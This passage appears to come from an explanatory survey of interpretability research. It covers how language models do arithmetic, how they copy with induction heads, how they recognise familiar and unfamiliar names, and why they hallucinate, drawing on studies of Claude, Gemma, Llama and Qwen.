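To see why the model makes mistakes, the researchers compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons didn't cause the failures. But together they gave the correct answer a little less support, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the wrong scores. This small difference probably explains only part of the errors.

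The modular addition network also adds up partial clues, from its five frequencies, so this approach isn't a weakness in itself. Its clues are accurate for every pair of numbers, while many of the neurons in Llama-3-8B respond to only some of the problems they should cover. There is also no sign that a better method replaces the heuristics late in training. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout training, the heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

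Nikankin and colleagues didn't test larger numbers, which Llama-3-8B splits into several tokens. A neuron that raises the scores of the tokens from 150 to 180 can't produce a multi-token answer in one step, so the model would need an additional mechanism. The researchers also caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

### Addition features in other kinds of text

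In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using both approximate and exact steps. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit. The second set includes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

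If the rough estimate is within four of the true sum, the last digit is enough to correct it. If it is off by six or more, the nearest number with the right last digit is wrong by ten or more. An estimate that far off should therefore produce an answer with the last digit right and the tens wrong, though Lindsey and colleagues don't report testing for this.

The last-digit feature isn't limited to problems written as sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in:

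- a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45
- a table of costs, where a figure of $26,880 rises by about $9,000 to $35,820
- a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication, 1995, is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

When researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model changed the year it predicted in the citation from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. This suggests that the feature helped produce the year and wasn't merely active while the model recalled a memorised date.

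The addition features can also supply an intermediate result. When the prompt contains (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally push the model to answer 9, but here they also feed into later features that lead to 27. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as suggestive of a general strategy. If so, the model can reuse one addition step in many larger calculations without learning a new version for each.

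This is good evidence that training produced a component with many uses, but weaker evidence that the component works beyond the training data. Journal citations were fairly common in the public datasets the researchers used to examine the features, and Claude had probably trained on many of them. The examples were also chosen because they succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. A stronger test would be to invent a journal, give its founding year in the prompt, and check whether the same feature helps to date a volume that cannot have appeared in training.

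### Copying unfamiliar sequences

Copying is easier to test on new inputs because a researcher can generate sequences that no model has seen. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why completing a repeated pair of tokens, A then B, takes two layers. At first, the vector for B contains no information about A. A previous token head in an earlier layer, like those in the IOI circuit, adds the information that A came just before B. When A appears again, the induction head uses that information to find B and makes the model more likely to predict it.

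The usual test is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^117 possible sequences of 25 tokens, far too many to memorise, so a model can predict the second half only by looking back at the first. The mechanism can do this because it compares tokens with each other, whatever they are. However, the individual tokens still appeared in training, as the numbers did in modular addition.

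*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) says that induction heads can "in some sense" work on out-of-distribution text, provided that patterns early in the text still hold later. If a story mentions Mr Smith and then introduces Mr Jones, an induction head will still copy from the earlier text, wrongly promoting "Smith" after the second "Mr".

Distance also limits copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested standard models with 1.7 billion parameters on repeated random sequences, and they copied less well as the distance between the two copies grew. These models had 13 to 15 active induction heads even on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a purpose-built copying component had only four active induction heads, yet copied almost perfectly at every length tested. A model with more induction heads therefore doesn't necessarily copy more reliably.

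Success on random tokens also doesn't show that the same heads do the copying in ordinary text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head that copies whole words and helps with tasks such as translating them. Models can use both kinds on meaningful text, but they need the heads that copy one token at a time to repeat nonsense. When the researchers ablated these token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

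### Conditions that favour extension

These cases suggest that a mechanism is more likely to work on new inputs if its rule doesn't depend on particular tokens, if the model can recombine its parts, and if the new input still triggers it.

Induction heads show the benefit of a rule that doesn't depend on particular tokens, since they are tested on arbitrary tokens. Copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues also support this, as Pythia models used much the same computation for rare and common words. For arithmetic, the benefit is only inferred. Many of the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic promote particular numbers, which should limit them to a familiar range, but Nikankin and colleagues didn't test numbers outside that range.

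Controlled experiments support recombination, but only in small models trained on invented facts. When researchers changed which parameters the layers shared or which positions a fact had appeared in, the models' ability to combine facts also changed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one swap in a citation shows that an addition feature can contribute to a different task, but we are only inferring that the model could combine it with an entirely new one.

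The best evidence on triggering comes from giving language models the same arithmetic problems in different forms. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) additions and subtractions written in digits and in words. The models answered without writing out intermediate steps. Their median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

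The researchers identified the parts of each model's MLP layers that mattered most for sums written in digits. When those parts contributed little to an answer in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed more, the answer was more likely to be right, but far from certain. A model can therefore have a mechanism that works well and still fail because a new format doesn't engage it.

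*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on arithmetic written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem as code or a word problem but failed on it in symbols, the researchers copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

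Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the activations copied into the failed run came from a run that had solved the same sum, so they may already have contained the answer. The neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read the answer from layer 19 with more than 50% accuracy. The result shows that the rest of the model can still use these neurons' output in the format where it failed, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the numbers or had recognised them and then calculated wrongly.

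Researchers could distinguish these two failures by intervening before the calculation starts. For a sum written in words, they could replace the early vectors for "forty-four" and "twenty-two" with those for "44" and "22", and leave the later computation alone. If the model then gave the right answer, the arithmetic would be intact, and the fault would lie in turning the words into a form that triggers it.

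## What happens inside a model when it invents facts about an unfamiliar name?

A sum written in words may fail to trigger arithmetic that the model can do. A question can also trigger an answer when the model doesn't know the fact, which leads to a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Lindsey and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this happens inside a model, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar and unfamiliar names.

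Language models learn to guess in the first stage of training, when they predict the next word of existing text. When Claude was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the markers that normally set out a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball", although it knew nothing about such a person. The next word would very likely name a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction. Fine-tuning then teaches the model not to guess when it answers a user. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

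### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

To explain the apology, the researchers drew an attribution graph of the features that contributed to it. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. On the Batkin question, the graph shows two competing routes:

1. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features. Refusing is the default in this sense.
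2. The tokens of Batkin's name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name one.
4. The push to refuse is stronger, so the reply begins with an apology.

In a question about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the group of "can't answer" features. The route that names a sport then determines the output, and Claude answers "Basketball".

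The hallucination occurred when Claude was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the features that had suppressed the refusal for Jordan were active here too, though more weakly. Recognising the name was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. It then gave a plausible title from Karpathy's field. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the "known answer" features were inactive and Claude declined to name a paper.

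### Which steps did the researchers test?

The graph describes a simplified replacement for Claude that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP layers and reuses the attention patterns from the original run. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about how Claude works, and the researchers tested it by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in Claude itself.

| Proposed step | Evidence |
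|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation activates the "can't answer" features | The attribution graph |
| Unknown-name features encourage refusal | The graph, but strengthening these features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question |
| Known-name features prevent refusal | Strengthening them made Claude pick a seemingly random sport for Batkin and hallucinate about Batson. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" |
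| Recognising Karpathy allowed the false answer | Suppressing the recognition features strongly eventually produced a refusal |
| Claude chose the title because it links Karpathy with deep learning | The researchers' interpretation |

The best-supported claim is that the known-name features can prevent a refusal, because changing them altered Claude's replies in both directions. Changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so some of these changes have to agree with the graph.

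Even when an intervention changed Claude's reply, it had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Pushing a feature far outside its usual range shows what effect it can have, but not how much it contributed to the original reply. This limitation matters most in the Karpathy example, because the recognition features were only weakly active when Claude produced the false title.

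### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the 2B and 9B versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a score of

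s_known = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known and f_unknown are the shares of known and unknown names that activate the feature. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names. To find features that work for all four kinds of name, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across them and chose the feature with the highest.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan". A typo can therefore make a famous person look unfamiliar inside the model, even though most readers would still recognize the name. Such a typo could turn an answer into a refusal without changing the question's meaning, though the study doesn't test this.

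On ordinary web text, the features' activity in Gemma 2 2B had almost no correlation with the probability of the token (0.07 for the known-name feature and 0.00 for the unknown-name feature). This suggests that they don't just measure how expected a token is, even though famous names are easier to predict than obscure ones. The features are still imperfect detectors, since the unknown-name feature was active for only 53% of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended in Gemma 2 2B, and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B.

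To test what the features cause, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Llama the known-name direction did not reduce refusals.

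Claude showed the opposite imbalance. Strengthening its known-name features produced hallucinations, but strengthening its unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse to answer the Jordan question. The studies show that recognition affects refusal, but not that the models connect the two in the same way.

The steering applied to Gemma was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own. The results can be uneven. Without steering, the model claimed that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it wrote near-nonsense about baseball.

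The Gemma study also examined attention, which Claude's attribution graph holds fixed. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 retrieve facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Recognition may therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it answers.

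It is less clear how a model recognises a name. *Localising recognition* notes that a sparse autoencoder can reveal a recognition feature without showing how the model computes it. The post looks for a small set of neurons that separates known names from unknown ones.

### Fine-tuning and an existing signal

Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned to act as an assistant. The same directions also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. This suggests that the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that fine-tuning connected this existing signal to refusal.

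Steering alone is not strong evidence for this. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so many directions should keep roughly the same meaning, and steering hard enough along one of them might cause a refusal that the model normally produces in another way. A second test partly answers this objection. The researchers altered the chat model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This change adds no artificial signal, so it is better evidence that the chat model normally relies on the direction.

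Some models have an internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but don't refuse to answer questions about either. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked four models about real and invented Polish people and cities. In all four, a probe on the model's activations would rank a random real name as more familiar than a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Yet Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never refused in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4-12B refused, in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. It refused more than half the time when asked about a real athlete, writer or musician, but only 3% of the time when asked about a real city.

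Some of the probes' success may come from surface differences between real and invented names. A classifier that saw only letter patterns reached 79% on the same measure, and the probes scored 7 to 15 points higher.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B on questions about athletes. A direction for familiarity, added in one layer, moved refusals both ways:

| Athletes in the question | Normal refusal rate | After steering |
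|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 100%, towards "unfamiliar" |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | 0%, towards "familiar" |

Once it stopped refusing, the model fluently invented biographies. The effect in the second direction is much stronger than the earlier study found in Gemma 2, even though the steering was weaker. The dose formula implies that the added vector was about 39% as long as the model's own vector for the first row and 13% for the second. However, the steering acted on every token of the reply as well as on the question, so it could have changed how the model continued an answer as well as whether it began one. The results also come from 42 athletes in each of three groups, and the steering direction was computed from the same athletes.

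### Features that detect but don't control

A feature can distinguish unfamiliar names without influencing how the model responds to them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found such a feature in layer 22 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones. Strengthening it by a factor of up to 50 never changed whether the model refused to answer. This seems to conflict with the earlier study of the same model, in which it almost always refused.

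The results may differ because the feature was strengthened in different layers. The heads that retrieve facts are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22 comes too late to affect them. The earlier study steered middle layers, which left more later layers to respond. The amount and method of strengthening also differed, so the two results are compatible.

Galeone and colleagues argue more generally that detecting and controlling are separate. They compared a direction for detecting invented names with one for producing refusals and found a cosine of 0.12, where 1 would mean the directions were identical. The cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, and fine-tuning barely changed it. They interpret this as a small but real alignment that dates from the first stage of training.

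The way they built the directions could produce that number on its own. Each direction is the average unembedding vector of one list of words minus the average for another list. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists have four. "I" is on the positive side for both directions, "The" is on the negative side for both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

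(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (√0.4 × √0.5) = 0.11

This is only an approximation, because real word vectors are not at exact right angles. But it offers a simple explanation for why the values are similar across models, and it makes the cosine poor evidence about where recognition or refusal comes from. The failed steering is more informative because it tests the model's behaviour.

### Is refusal always the default?

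Kazei (2026) proposes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that some models answer by default and refuse only when something triggers a refusal. The evidence comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. Every refusal was on a question about events after the model's training data ended. The model answered two thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events wrongly, but refused none of them.

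A feature search supports this reading. One feature that promotes "As", the start of "As of my knowledge cutoff", was active for every refusal and 49% of the wrong answers. The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The strongest candidates tracked the topic or the phrasing, which might be expected if a hallucination is an ordinary attempt to answer without the fact. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's vectors, so the search could have missed such a feature.

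Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude as a model that refuses by default. The refusal rate can't establish this, because a high rate could come either from a default that nothing suppressed or from a trigger that most of the questions contained. An obvious candidate for the trigger is a year, which nearly all of these questions mentioned. In Claude, the evidence for a default comes from the features that activate and suppress the refusal.

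Kazei attributes the differences between models to fine-tuning. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. Kazei's explanation is plausible and fits the models in the Polish study that never refused, but nobody has yet trained the same base model with and without this refusal training and compared the resulting circuits.

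The Qwen experiments also show that counting refusals by their opening words can overcount them. When researchers steered the model towards refusal on questions it had previously answered wrongly, 97% of replies opened with typical refusal words, but only 30% were refusals. The others went on to answer. Simply forcing the model to begin with those words had much the same effect. Claude's attribution graphs start from the first token of the apology, so they show how a refusal begins but not whether the model then answers anyway.

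Pushing Qwen away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers to questions it had previously declined. At least 93% of its correct answers stayed correct under the same push. Qwen had therefore mostly been refusing questions it could not answer correctly, and when pushed to answer them, it mainly guessed.

### Names in another language

Most research on name recognition uses English. To test whether recognition depends on the language of the question, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions such as "Kim jest …?" and applied them to English ones such as "Who is …?", then did the reverse. In four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their performance at separating well-known names from invented ones.

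That first test reused the names from training. On new names, the probes kept 98% to 100% in Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. Both tests changed only the words around the name, so they provide little evidence about whether a model recognises the same person in Arabic or Chinese script. They also measured the activations without changing them. The steering used only Polish prompts, so it is unknown whether one direction controls refusals in both languages.

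The language of the training text has a clearer effect on which names seem familiar to a model. The correlation between a name's familiarity score and its page views on Polish Wikipedia averaged 0.57 for Bielik-11B and 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one PLLuM model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Bielik-11B also answered more accurately about names with more page views. It was right 6% of the time about the least-viewed tenth of names and 68% of the time about the most-viewed tenth.

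### Errors with no unfamiliar name

The Karpathy error shows the limit of any safeguard based on recognising names, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes in its subtitle between familiarity with an entity and factual reliability. Some questions contain no obscure name. When Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor. The question mentions only a famous prize and a year, and the name the model needed, Rod Steiger, is the answer.

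A signal for this kind of error would have to reflect uncertainty about the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. They found a feature that also responds to text about undisclosed or unresolved matters, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. It separated wrong answers from right ones moderately well: given one of each at random, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time. The questions were about films, cities and songs. A maths problem such as the one with "5 dollars" in it contains no fact about a person or place for the model to recognise, and none of these studies tested whether a similar signal precedes mistakes on such problems.

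## Are hallucinations learned patterns applied where they do not hold?

Claude credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write, but the paper was from his field. Many hallucinations are similar in that they are false but the right kind of answer. One possible explanation is that the model learned a pattern that was accurate in its training context, and a similar input triggers this pattern, which then overrides the evidence that should determine the answer. That evidence may be in the prompt, such as an article the model has to summarise, or in facts the model has learned.

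The hypothesis fails for a given error if:

- the model never had the evidence, so there was nothing to override
- the pattern was never accurate, as when a model repeats a misconception from its training text
- the supposed trigger doesn't bring the error back in other prompts
- making the pattern more common in training doesn't make the error more common.

### Fragments that bring back the same error

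*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model hallucinates when part of the prompt is more strongly associated with a false output than the rest is with the true one. In one example, OLMo-7B has to name a successful singer from New York whose name starts with "El", such as Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, although the added detail is no reason to choose him, because John wrote songs for that film.

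They measure the association between a prompt fragment s and a piece of output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

The fragment s is a set of tokens in their original order, with gaps allowed. P(o) is how often the output contains o across all prompts, and P(o | s) is how often it does so when the prompt contains s. If a name appears in 1% of outputs overall but in 20% of outputs when the fragment is present, Ψ is ln 20, or about 3. A value of zero means no association.

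Their main proposition is that, if the fragments act independently,

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

where the sum covers every fragment of the prompt. The output starts from its general frequency, and each fragment then makes it more or less likely. If the true and false outputs are equally common in general, the false one wins whenever its associations add up to more.

The independence assumption can't be literally true, because fragments overlap. A prompt that contains "New York" also contains "New" and "York". Two fragments that each have a Ψ of 3 would raise an output's probability from a base rate of 1% to 1% × 20 × 20, or 400%. The proposition is therefore more useful for picturing competing associations than for calculating probabilities.

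To find a trigger, Sun and colleagues start from a known false output and make 512 variants of the prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones. They score each token by its association with the false output, keep the 20 highest-scoring, extend each by one token, and repeat. They then test the resulting fragment by placing it in new text, filling the gaps with random tokens or text from another language model, and counting how often the same false output returns.

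Fragments half as long as the original prompt reproduced the error 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B. Fragments found by the best standard method for identifying influential tokens did so 19.8% and 27.5% of the time. The Llama result ranged from 18.7% on questions with false premises to 86.8% on questions with numerical answers. But on the numerical questions, fragments from the standard methods also reproduced the error 54% to 58% of the time. Almost any half of those prompts may be enough to reproduce the error, so the particular trigger explains less than the 86.8% suggests.

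Because OLMo's training text is public, the researchers could calculate what share of the documents containing a trigger also contain the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error, which is good evidence that the associations come from training. It is weaker evidence that the associations make answers false, because correct answers presumably depend on associations too. Running the same search on correct answers would show whether hallucinations differ in this respect.

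### A common fact displaces a rarer one

Training a model on chosen facts gives a stronger test, because the researcher decides in advance which patterns will compete. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, which uses the term overshadowing for cases where a common association displaces a rarer one. For example, when they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were missing.

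In their training data, m statements lead to a common answer and n statements, which share most of the same tokens, lead to a rarer one. The relative hallucination rate is

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the prompts where that answer is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 45/90, or 0.5. Dividing by the 90% adjusts for how well the model learned the common fact.

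Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, with ratios of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1. The rate followed

R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio m/n, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The relation can only hold over a limited range, since it gives a negative rate when P is below P_c and has no upper limit.

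Relations of the same form held for model size, with more overshadowing in larger models, and for the ratio of the prompt's length to the length of its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", this ratio is 7, because only one of the seven words, "singer", distinguishes the prompt from one about another kind of famous person.

These errors can't come from false training data, because every statement was correct by construction. Zhang and colleagues also tested the relations on new cases, using them to predict hallucination rates in existing models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate. For an actual rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean predicting 46% or 54%.

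It is less certain that the effect of size carries over to ordinary models. The synthetic training set had 19.6 million tokens according to the paper's text, but 1.96 million according to a table. Even the larger figure is far below the 300 billion tokens normally used to train Pythia-160M, one of the smallest model designs in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reverse the displacement while a model was answering. They remove a word from the prompt and see which answers stay likely without it. If X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt without the word, each candidate answer y gets the score

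log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, another model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who isn't African. Removing the word "African" should leave Bengio about as likely an answer, so his score drops and answers that depend on the word move up.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method raised accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on proverbs that had to end in an unusual word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions where the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned. The method only reweights the model's own probabilities, so in the cases it fixed, the neglected word already had some influence on them.

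### An unrelated sentence chooses the wrong answer

A trigger is easier to study when researchers add it themselves. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an unrelated sentence before a factual question. Llama-3 8B answered "French" when asked for the original language of a work called *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when the prompt began with a sentence about Honda producing the Civic. The researchers' explanation is that the model combined the question's request for a language with the added sentence's association with Japan.

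The addition changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's across about 106 million sentence-question pairs. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% in Llama-3 and from 38.2% to 35.3% in Mistral, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a wrong answer.

People then examined 500 candidate answers that became likely only after the addition. Of these, 84.4% were the right kind of answer, 81.6% used a recognisable property of the added sentence, and 71.0% met both criteria. The 71.0% adds little to the other two figures, since 68.9% would meet both criteria if they were independent. The 81.6% is the most informative figure, because a model will usually name a language when a question calls for one, whatever comes before it.

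Cheng and colleagues also traced two competing pathways in the models, one that relies on the question and one that brings in the added sentence. Ablating important heads in the second pathway could turn "Japanese" back into "French". This fits the hypothesis closely, because the model could still produce its original answer once the competing information was gone. The pattern was probably useful in training, since neighbouring sentences in ordinary text usually concern the same subject.

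### Structure that the input doesn't contain

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, tested how models respond to input that contains little or no evidence. They shuffled text in chunks of 30 words, then smaller chunks, and finally single words, and used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in Pythia-160M. More features became active as the chunks got smaller. With single words, the count rose by an average of 81 in layer 9, where the effect was largest. In CLIP, a model that processes images, shuffling small patches of a picture activated up to 38 extra features.

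They also trained autoencoders on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of pure noise. When they later showed the model real photographs, many of the features each responded to a consistent kind of object. Adding some of these features to the activations for unrelated photographs changed the model's label to the matching object.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers impose familiar concepts on meaningless input, but the measurements allow other explanations. The autoencoders for text had trained on ordinary writing, so shuffled words would give them unfamiliar vectors, which they might need more features to reconstruct. The extra features could then reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Random directions in CLIP's vector space would be a useful baseline for the noise experiment, because CLIP places similar images near each other and even a random direction might pick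 out photographs of similar things.

Their last experiment concerns actual hallucinations. Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active in layer 11 while Gemma read an article explained about 27% of the variation in scores on articles held out of the analysis. Setting ten of the 16,384 features to zero lowered the average score in the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72.

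Part of that drop may be regression to the mean. The researchers chose these summaries for their high scores, so any change that made Gemma write a different summary would probably have lowered the average. Zeroing ten random features would show how large this effect is. The articles were also ordinary, coherent text, and nothing links the ten features to those that shuffling activates. The study therefore gives some evidence that particular features contribute to unfaithful summaries, but not that a surplus of imagined concepts causes them.

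### When the evidence is in the prompt

It is often hard to tell whether a model had the right information, unless that information was in the prompt. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer that departs from evidence in the prompt an out-of-context hallucination. The paper studies Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

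Since only attention connects positions, the researchers isolate, at each layer, the part of its output that comes directly from the evidence:

B = Σ_a Σ_s α_{a,s} v_{a,s}

Here a indexes the attention heads and s indexes the evidence tokens. α is the share of its attention that head a gives to token s, and v is the vector that the head copies from that token. The researchers can then delete or strengthen B during a run without changing the prompt.

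With B deleted, models still gave the correct fact in only 10% to 17% of the cases where they had correctly stated it from the evidence. The researchers also tested real hallucinations from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people have checked against their sources, by having each model continue an answer from just before the false statement. The models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time with the evidence intact, and 8% to 14% of the time without its contribution.

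They next looked at points where the models still chose wrongly. The percentages imply 80 of these across the three models. The wrong token was typically about 220 times as probable as the supported one, so these were not close decisions. The researchers added the evidence's contribution again at four times its strength:

| | No addition | Evidence, four times | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
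| Chose the supported token | 0% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Went on to state the supported fact | 28.8% | 57.5% | 25.0% |

The random vectors make this convincing, because a disturbance of the same size doesn't have the same effect. In many of these cases, the model had processed the evidence but gave it too little weight when choosing the next token. That supports the part of the hypothesis about overridden evidence, but it doesn't show what favoured the wrong token. It could be an association from training, another detail in the prompt or the model's own earlier words.

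### Errors that need no misapplied pattern

Some false answers have no obvious pattern behind them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess.

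Their explanation extends a result by Kalai and Vempala (2023) in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ann, three about Ben, and one each about Cal, Dee and Eve. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that it was the only one about that person, so the other nine don't help recover the date.

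The mathematician Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about 30% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people the model has never read about. A model that imitates the source will make such statements at about the same rate, and its guesses about these people's birthdays will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 30% of its birthday statements will be wrong.

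The number of facts that appear once in the training set only indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. It may have memorised Cal's birthday, for example.

The formal result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training statements whose question appears only once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training statements. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between how often the model gives answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training text. With only ten statements, the formula guarantees nothing. With a million statements, an sr of 30% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18%. With 100 million it must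 be at least 28%.

A model can avoid this limit by always replying "I don't know". Such a model would be badly calibrated, because that reply is rare in ordinary text. The result therefore applies to base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable after fine-tuning.

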